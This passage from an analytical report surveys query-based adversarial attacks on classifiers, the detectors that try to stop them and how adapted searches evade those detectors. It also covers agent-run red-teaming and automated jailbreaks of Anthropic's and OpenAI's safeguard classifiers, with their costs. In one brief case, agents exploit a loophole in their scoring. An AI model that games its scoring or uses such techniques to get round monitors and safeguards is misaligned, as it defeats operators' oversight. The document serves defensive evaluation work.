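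Lee, Fang and Chang also begin by collecting similar queries, but then follow the classifier's score for the first picture's label through the sequence. In a search, each query depends on earlier answers, so the scores tend to follow a trend. Scores for stills from a fixed camera should vary without one. Once a sequence has at least 15 queries, a statistical test checks for a trend. The operator can use this method even if customers see only labels, because the classifier computes the scores anyway.

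| Detector | Attack queries caught | Queries before detection | False alarms | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, one record per account | about 2%, by design | 51 or slightly more | 0.1%, by design | 512 bytes per query |
| Blacklight | 62% to 100% | 2 to 48 | under 0.1% | 2 GB per million queries |
| Query Provenance Analysis | 96% on average | 20 on average | 0.04% on average | grows with the number of queries |
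| Lee and colleagues, scores over time | 98% to 100% | within 20 on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, on average | none in 300 harmless sequences per collection | about 25 MB in the test |

Each row comes from the developers' own tests, and results can change considerably when someone else does the testing. Blacklight caught 95% of the Boundary Attack's queries on ImageNet in its developers' targeted tests, but 3% in untargeted tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues. The last row's false-alarm figure counts whole sequences, not single queries, so it isn't comparable with the others.

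None of these detectors can recognise a transfer attack that sends only one picture. Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest combining their detector with training the classifier on adversarial examples made on other models. In their experiment, this reduced the success rate of a simple transfer attack from 74% to 14%, but nearly doubled the classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures, from 7.8% to 14.6%.

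### What false alarms cost honest users

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a detector on a service that receives a million honest queries a day stops 1,000 of them. If one tester runs RayS on the same day and the detector catches all 328 queries of a median search, three-quarters of the alarms still concern honest users. At 0.04%, the average for Query Provenance Analysis, the detector would stop 400 honest queries and catch about 315 from the search. Query Provenance Analysis reports that 98% of its alarms were correct, but attack queries made up 1% of its test traffic, which would be about 10,000 a day on a service with a million daily queries.

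The harm a false alarm does to an honest user depends on how the operator responds. Li, Shan and colleagues chose to reject suspicious queries because an honest user then loses only one answer. If the operator closes the account instead, an honest user who sends 1,000 pictures has a 63% chance of losing it, assuming each picture has an independent 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a false-alarm rate about 100 times lower. Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that 0.1% may be too high in practice.

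The operator can also wait for several alarms before closing an account. If it waits for seven, the same honest user's risk of losing the account falls to about one in 12,000. A search that sets off an alarm on nearly every query would reach seven almost immediately, so waiting would barely delay stopping it.

This calculation is too optimistic for some users, because false alarms aren't spread evenly. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested frames from videos of people's faces, which are naturally very similar. Blacklight raised false alarms on 31.7% of them, and PIHA, another detector that compares hashes, on 23.7%. The rate for Query Provenance Analysis was 0.23%. Someone who uploads 100 frames of a family video could therefore set off about 32 Blacklight alarms, while most other users set off none.

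A third possible response is to give the suspected tester misleading answers. This could waste many of the tester's queries, but an honest user who sets off an alarm would get a wrong answer without knowing it. The operator also has to make sure that none of the misleading answers helps the search.

### Why better detection brings more false alarms

Every detector of this kind needs a rule for how similar two pictures must be to count as a match. Requiring less similarity catches more of a search but also stops more honest users whose pictures happen to look alike. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) tried to calculate the limits of this trade-off in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*.

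Their first model is a very simple detector that rounds each colour value to the nearest step and raises an alarm only if every rounded value matches an earlier picture. Each honest picture normally rounds to its own list of values, but with probability α it doesn't, and the model counts this as a false alarm. A tester adds a small random change to a picture with d colour values. If s is the chance that one value at the centre of its step still rounds to the same step afterwards, all d values do so with probability sᵈ. The detection rate therefore satisfies

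detection rate ≤ 1 − (1 − α)(1 − sᵈ).

(The paper has (1 − s)ᵈ in place of 1 − sᵈ. That is the probability that every value changes step, when one is enough to avoid a match. The published limit is still true, but much weaker.)

For a CIFAR-10 picture, d is 3,072. With α at 0.1% and normally distributed changes, the detector can catch at most 99.8% of probes if the standard deviation of the changes is 10% of a step, 82% if it is 12.5%, and 7% if it is 15%. The operator can widen the steps, but then more pictures from honest users will round to the same values. Real detectors are less fragile because they accept a partial match. Blacklight, for instance, needs just over half of the hashes to match.

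Hooda and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the detection rate for a broad class of detectors that use a similarity threshold. The limit depends on the size of the tester's random changes, the average distance between honest pictures and how faithfully the fingerprint preserves distances. It drops noticeably below 100% only when the changes are about as large as the distance between two unrelated pictures. Search programs use much smaller changes, so the limit hardly restricts detectors in practice.

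Their experiments are more informative. They measured false alarms for the Blacklight and PIHA fingerprints on two picture collections, using up to a million pictures from each. With both fingerprints, a threshold that caught more probes also raised more false alarms. Larger probes made this trade-off worse for the operator, but they also give the tester a poorer estimate of which way to move.

Blacklight's developers found the same trade-off on CIFAR-10 when they allowed testers three times the usual perturbation size. Lowering the required number of matching hashes from 25 to 15 raised the share of HopSkipJump searches detected from 55% to 70%, and the share of Boundary Attack searches detected from 75% to 100%. The false-alarm rate rose from almost zero to 0.74% of honest queries.

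Detectors that look at more than the similarity between queries can catch more searches with fewer false alarms. Lee and colleagues tested 100 sequences of 50 camera stills for each of two picture collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With its standard settings, Blacklight raised false alarms on all 100 sequences in the CIFAR-10 test and 96 in the ImageNet test. After retuning, it raised none, but it detected only 53 of 100 searches in the CIFAR-10 test and 41 of 100 in the ImageNet test. The detector that follows scores over time found every search and raised no alarms on the stills. However, the stills came from only a few cameras, and a slow change such as a sunset might also produce a trend in the scores.

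### Searches adapted to the detector

According to Li, Zhang and colleagues, a 2023 study by Ryan Feng and colleagues found that searches adapted to such defences could defeat them. The two newer detectors were developed partly in response to that study. In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, adapted searches succeeded on an average of 78% of pictures against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA, but only 4% against Query Provenance Analysis. The highest rate against Query Provenance Analysis was 20%, for the Square Attack on CIFAR-10, which sometimes succeeds within ten queries, before the detector has enough queries to examine.

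Lee and colleagues report that no adapted search succeeded against the first stage of their detector within 50,000 queries. This is weaker evidence of the detector's strength than it seems, because adapted versions of HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack also never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 in the same experiment. Li, Zhang and colleagues had earlier measured success rates of 82% and 98% for those programs. The 2026 test used only 20 pictures per collection and a smaller query budget, and its adapted searches may have been less effective.

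Both teams also used an adaptation method designed for older detectors. Someone who studied the new detectors might find a different method, so these results don't show how long the improvement will last.

### Returning less and slowing down

Operators can also use controls that don't compare queries, such as returning less information. Lee and colleagues consider score-based programs easy to hinder by truncating the scores or adding noise. Withholding scores doesn't stop label-only programs, but it may help a stateful detector, because Chen, Carlini and Wagner found signs that searches with scores are harder to detect.

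Hiding a filter's scores doesn't affect people who upload pictures to a social network, because they never saw the scores. It may matter a lot to a business that buys a moderation service, which might use the scores to set a stricter threshold for a children's site or to send doubtful pictures to a human moderator. The business could still do this with truncated scores, but adding heavy noise to the scores would send some pictures to the wrong place.

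Rate limits stop long searches more easily than short ones. At 2,400 posts a day, RayS's median search of 328 queries takes just over three hours. To stretch it to a month, the operator would have to limit each account to 11 uploads a day, which would annoy ordinary users who post many photographs at once. HopSkipJump's median search for the same goal takes 3,591 queries, so a limit of 120 a day would stretch it to a month. Either limit works only if the tester can't easily get more accounts.

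### Identity checks and bans

The operator can make accounts harder to get with identity checks, such as asking for a phone number, a credit card or a fee. An honest user goes through the check once, but a tester who loses an account at every alarm has to repeat it each time. If each account costs $5 to open, the search that set off 97 alarms costs about $485 in accounts. In the cost formula from earlier, this adds to the cost of any query that leads to a ban.

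Identity checks burden honest users beyond the $5 cost. Some people have no credit card, and others, such as people reporting abuse, have good reasons to stay anonymous. The operator also has to store the identity data securely. A mistaken ban does more harm when the checks work well, because an honest user can't easily open another account. An operator with strict identity checks therefore needs fewer false alarms or a quick appeal process.

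Operators can examine traffic in batches, as the UK AI Security Institute advises, as well as judging queries as they arrive. Batch review gives them time to look at a whole pattern of queries before closing an account.

### Why authorised testers need exemptions

All these controls also affect authorised testers. An auditor and a criminal running HopSkipJump send the same kind of queries, and a detector that receives only pictures and scores can't tell them apart. Rejected queries leave gaps in the search, a rate limit may make it too slow to finish, and a ban ends it. The auditor might then report that the classifier resisted the search when the detector had stopped it.

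An operator who wants to know how easily the classifier can be fooled has to exempt the tester's account from rejections, rate limits and bans. The operator should still log the queries, since someone could steal or misuse an exempt account. It should also keep the test queries' fingerprints out of any store shared across accounts, or an honest user who uploads a similar picture might set off an alarm.

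An exempt test measures the classifier without the protection that ordinary attackers face. To find out whether the detector works, the operator needs a second test from an ordinary account, with the controls on and a promise to restore the account afterwards. If the first test succeeds after 300 queries and the detector stops the second after 20, the classifier is weak but the detector protects it, at least against that program.

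## What automation leaves to people

Before a search program can run, someone has to decide what to test for, write a check that recognises success and get access to the classifier. Afterwards someone has to work out what the result means. Researchers have automated parts of this work, including some of the design of search programs, but people still do most of it.

### The work around the loop

The tester first has to choose a harm. "Inappropriate content" could mean nudity, gore or hateful memes, and a filter that resists a search on one may fail on another. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would need to spend to make each of four leading language models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its estimate for Grok 4.5 was under $300, and $24 in the area where the model was weakest. A program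 can test all three areas, but the classifier's answers don't show that these matter more than, say, fraud.

People also have to define success. For a picture with a limit on the perturbation size, the program can check this alone with a subtraction. For malware, Xu, Qi and Evans needed a sandbox. For language models, the check has to recognise a harmful answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on a set of safety filters for its models, includes instructions for an automated grader. The grader compares each answer with a list of topics that a full answer would cover, and the answer must cover a minimum number of them. The grader also considers technical depth and whether the steps are usable. Someone who knows the subject has to write or at least check the list, and someone has to set the minimum. If the minimum is too low, vague answers count as successes, and if it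 is too high, the test misses answers that would help an attacker a little.

Errors in the check matter more in a search than in a fixed test, because the program keeps whatever passes. Suppose a sandbox wrongly accepts one broken file in 1,000. A person who examines ten files will probably not notice the error. If a program tries 960 altered copies, there is a 62% chance that the sandbox will wrongly accept at least one, and the program will report that file as a success.

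The tester also needs starting inputs. For untargeted tests on pictures, this is the easiest part to automate, because random noise often works. But a test of a content filter also needs pictures that the filter correctly blocks, and possessing the worst of them may be illegal. Collections of real examples need sorting too, as Xu, Qi and Evans's malware archive did.

The tester has to fit the program to the service. A program can work out how a service resizes or compresses pictures, but only if someone has given it a list that includes the right method. Search programs also have settings, such as step size, that the tester may need to change for each new target. When a search fails, the program receives the same string of "block" answers whether the cause is a robust classifier, a bad setting or a mistake in the code that sends the pictures.

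Access depends mostly on trust. An operator that exempts an account from bans wants to know who will be responsible for any misuse. A program could fill in the application form, but a person or an organisation has to take that responsibility.

People's last job is to confirm and interpret the results. Automated graders raise false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 answers are harmful, and the grader catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, only about 16% of the answers it flags are harmful. Someone has to read the flagged answers and then decide whether the confirmed failures are serious enough to delay a release.

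### Thirteen defences and no common attack

People also had to design the attacks, at least in 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 defences against adversarial examples that had appeared at the three main machine-learning conferences. Nearly all of the developers had tried adaptive attacks on their own defences. In this literature, an *adaptive attack* is one designed for a particular defence, whereas the adaptive tests described earlier react to each answer. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all 13 defences, and found that most added no robustness.

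The researchers had white-box access and investigated each defence separately. They read the paper describing the defence to look for reasons it might fail, studied the code and formed a hypothesis. They then wrote a loss function for the attack, chose a method for increasing the loss, and revised both when the attack failed.

Someone who has read and understood how the k-Winners-Take-All defence works won't mistake the failure of a gradient-based attack for robustness. The defence keeps the k largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture changes which outputs survive, so the predictions change abruptly and the gradient gives no useful direction for an attack.

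A less obvious problem was that, in several of the original evaluations, a higher loss didn't reliably mean that the classifier was closer to a mistake. An attack could then find the highest possible loss and still not fool the classifier. A program that uses such a loss function optimizes for the wrong goal and can't detect this from its own results.

Tramèr and colleagues identified six recurring themes in their attacks, such as concentrating on the one component that a complicated defence depends on. The most common theme applied to seven of the 13 defences and the least common to three. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot" be automated.

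That conclusion goes further than their evidence. They showed that no single strategy would have beaten every defence, which leaves open whether a program could learn to choose among strategies. They also report that well-known tools were enough for every defence. Choosing and combining these tools is difficult, but researchers have since tried to automate this kind of task.

The 13 cases may also overstate the difficulty for black-box testers. Many of the defences mislead attacks that use gradients, which a label-only program doesn't use. Tramèr and colleagues sometimes used black-box programs when a loss function was hard to differentiate. But they could read the source code of every defence, whereas someone testing a commercial service has to form hypotheses without it.

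### Programs that search for search programs

*Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks* (Fu, Dong and colleagues, 2021) describes AutoDA, a system that automatically designs part of a label-only attack. AutoDA keeps the loop of the Boundary Attack but searches for a better rule for proposing the next picture. The rule takes the original picture, the current candidate and random noise, and returns the proposed picture.

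A rule can have up to 20 steps, and each step is one of ten basic operations, such as adding two lists of numbers or measuring the length of one. AutoDA generates rules at random and applies two quick filters before it sends any queries. It first discards rules that don't use one of their inputs, then rules that fail to bring the picture closer to the original in any of ten trials. In 50 runs it generated about 125 billion rules, of which only about 35 million (0.028%) passed both filters and were tested on a classifier.

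The small classifier distinguished aeroplanes from cars and ran on the researchers' own machines. Each run could send it up to 500 million queries and took about two hours on one graphics card. Together, the 50 runs could use up to 25 billion queries in about 100 hours of computing. At the price Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy paid for GPT-5, that many queries would cost about $32 million, so this kind of search is practical only on a local model.

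The best rule has ten steps, half as many as the Boundary Attack's rule in the same notation. It also worked on much larger models. With fewer than 5,000 queries, it beat the Boundary Attack, a later variant called the Evolutionary Attack, and Sign-OPT. With more queries, Sign-OPT was slightly better on the harder targets. After 20,000 queries on one CIFAR-10 model trained to resist adversarial examples, the discovered rule succeeded on 57.4% of pictures and Sign-OPT on 60.3%. The comparison leaves out HopSkipJump, which was already available.

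People still made most of the decisions. Fu and colleagues chose the loop, the ten operations, both filters and the measure of a good rule. They started every rule with three useful steps, such as the direction from the candidate to the original, although a rule could ignore them. They also wrote the procedure that adjusts the step length. When they moved from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, the discovered rules no longer passed the second filter, and they had to reduce the starting value of one setting from 0.01 to 0.001. They expect a version for the ℓ∞ distance to need a different set of operations.

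*L-AutoDA* (2024) uses a language model to write rules instead of generating them at random. The model writes candidates for the same missing part of an existing attack program, and the system inserts each one, scores the result and uses the scores to guide the next round. This probably wastes fewer candidates than random generation, but a person still supplies the rest of the program.

### Agents that attack published defences

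An agent that could do what Tramèr and colleagues did would need to read a defence, get its code to run and devise an attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on this task. Each agent receives the code of a defended image classifier and 1,000 pictures, and must write a program that alters the pictures within a fixed limit. The agent succeeds if the classifier's accuracy falls below half its normal value. The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 from a self-study course that uses known defences rewritten to be easy to analyse.

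The researchers split the attack into four stages. For each stage, they counted how many of the 51 research implementations the best agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded on.

| Stage | Implementations completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier on a picture | 31 |
| Make its gradient computable | 22 |
| Take one useful step along the gradient | 13 |
| Extend this to a full attack | 11 |

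The agent failed on 20 of the 51 defences before it attacked anything. Much of the difficulty was ordinary software engineering. No agent beat any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, an old software library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. The later stages also showed a gap in the agent's understanding. When a gradient existed but didn't point in a useful direction, the agent never correctly worked out how to fix it. Tramèr and colleagues solved this problem by reading and thinking.

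Results improved quickly. In July 2025, four months after the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published a conference version with scores for a newer model and for several agents combined.

| Agent | Course exercises beaten | Research implementations beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
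| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did about equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 beat more than twice as many research implementations. A test using only the exercises would have missed most of that improvement. All of these models are more than a year old, and coding agents have improved greatly since, so the scores are better read as a lower bound than as an estimate of what agents can do in late 2026. The scores also come from white-box attacks. An agent testing a commercial service would have less code to deal with, but it would also have less information to work from.

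The benchmark took a lot of human work. Carlini and colleagues narrowed 612,495 papers to 211 that described suitably varied defences and had public code. They then tried to run the code, but most of it still didn't work after a few hours of effort, which left 46 papers. The agents therefore attacked defences that people had already managed to run. Each agent attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. At $50 an hour, a researcher who spent three hours getting one defence to run would cost $150, or 40 to 300 times as much.

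In *Claudini* (2026), agents started with 33 published white-box attacks on language models and a scoring script. They produced stronger attacks, mostly by recombining the published ones, but people had to step in when an agent exploited a loophole in the scoring.

### A claim of weeks saved

Companies now sell agents that run such tests on request. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe one from Dreadnode, their employer. *Red teaming* means testing a system by playing the attacker. The operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent picks from over 45 attack strategies, runs them, scores the answers and writes a report. According to the paper's subtitle, this cuts the time needed "from weeks to hours".

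The evidence for "hours" is one case study on Meta's Llama Scout, in which the agent ran 674 attacks on 68 harmful goals in about three hours without anyone writing code. The evidence for "weeks" is much weaker, because Dheekonda and colleagues didn't time anyone doing the same test by hand. They concede that a full test would take longer than their case study, and estimate days rather than weeks based on the company's internal work. They also say they haven't compared the agent's choice of strategies with an expert's.

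The paper reports a headline success rate of 85%, but it classes only 401 of the 674 attacks (59.5%) as full *jailbreaks*, meaning that the model gave the answer it was supposed to refuse. It classes another 20 as partial jailbreaks and 253 as refusals. The 85% matches the 573 attacks that scored at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of these, 421 scored at least 0.5, which is exactly the number of full and partial jailbreaks combined. The paper therefore seems to count the other 152 as refusals in one place and as successes in another.

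The same language model wrote the attacks and judged the answers. Dheekonda and colleagues warn that automated judges can misclassify answers or exaggerate their severity, and their system lets people correct the verdicts. At two minutes each, reading the 573 findings would take 19 hours, six times as long as the whole case study.

The agent probably saves the hours people used to spend connecting software libraries. To measure the saving, someone without a stake in the product would have to give the same targets to experts with and without the agent, and time all the work up to a confirmed list of findings. The 68 goals came from a ready-made collection, so the three hours don't include choosing the harms or writing the goals.

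*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) compares its own program with manual testing and other methods, with the same number of queries for each. Only the paper's program found many flaws in all six of the paper's categories. A program can send in minutes queries that would take a person days, so the comparison suggests that the program chose its queries well but doesn't show how much labour it saved. The developers were also testing their own product, and an expert still had to confirm the high-confidence findings.

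### People and programs on language-model safeguards

Both people and automated attacks have tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a post by the UK AI Security Institute, people found only one fully successful attack in more than 3,700 hours of red teaming. At 40 hours a week, that is nearly two years of work for one person.

One success is too few to give a reliable rate. If successes occur at random and at a constant rate, one success in 3,700 hours is consistent with anything from one every 660 hours to one every 146,000 hours. The rate also depends on who is trying, since an expert who has beaten similar systems may need far less time than the average participant. Attempts by people who share ideas also aren't independent.

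Anthropic continued to use human testers for the next version. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) credit red-teamers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. HackerOne, a company that runs bug-finding programmes, helped to organise the red-teaming. The UK institute, its American counterpart and FAR.AI also tested various versions of the system.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported an automated test that succeeded against two deployed safeguard classifiers. It used 660,000 queries and about $330 in fees against Anthropic's, and 800,000 queries and about $210 against OpenAI's. The program had taken months to develop, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The test ran on accounts exempt from bans, and the institute notes that repeated flags would probably have got an ordinary account banned. It advises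 operators to monitor traffic in batches.

The program and the human testers worked differently, so these figures don't show that a program does a human tester's job more cheaply. At one query a minute, a person would need 11,000 hours to send 660,000 queries, about three times the total hours of the human trials. The human testers must have worked mainly by thinking about what to try, while the program relied on a very large number of answers. An operator that limits or monitors query volume therefore hinders the program much more than the person.

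FAR.AI's later estimates compare models more directly, because it tested all four models under the same conditions. In July 2026 it found no attack that worked across a range of harmful requests on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000, while attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 succeeded for under $300. The $14,000 figure does not show that costs rose from the $330 the UK institute paid in fees, because the tests involved different models, methods and definitions of success. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also describes only what FAR.AI's own attacks could do.

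### The cost of having a program that works

The $330 is the cost of running a program that someone had already built. A tester who starts with nothing also has to pay for the months of development. If development costs D, each run costs r, and the program works on n occasions before it stops working, the average cost of a success is

D/n + r.

If one researcher spent three months on the program at $10,000 a month, D would be $30,000, about 90 times the fee for one run.

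| Successful runs | Average cost of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | $30,330 |
| 10 | $3,330 |
| 100 | $630 |

The salary is invented and the real project may have taken more people, but fees would still be a small part of the cost for anyone who runs the program only a few times.

For ordinary image classifiers, D is now close to zero because the Boundary Attack has been in a public toolbox for years, and anyone who can install software can run it. The remaining cost is r, which is why the earlier sections could treat queries, flags and accounts as the main costs. For the best-defended language models, most of the cost is still in D, so a low fee is a misleading guide to who could carry out such an attack.

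Operators can raise both costs. Query limits and account bans raise r. Changing the safeguard so that the old program fails reduces n and may force the tester to pay part of D again. Publication lowers the tester's costs, because a tester who reads a detailed paper pays only to reproduce the program. In the UK institute's case, reproduction still took a specialist several weeks.

Agents may lower D further. In *AutoAdvExBench*, they already did some of the engineering for a few dollars per defence in 2025, and they improved within months. They would do much less to reduce the cost of a test that an operator can act on, because that cost also includes deciding which harm matters, checking the grader and reading the findings.
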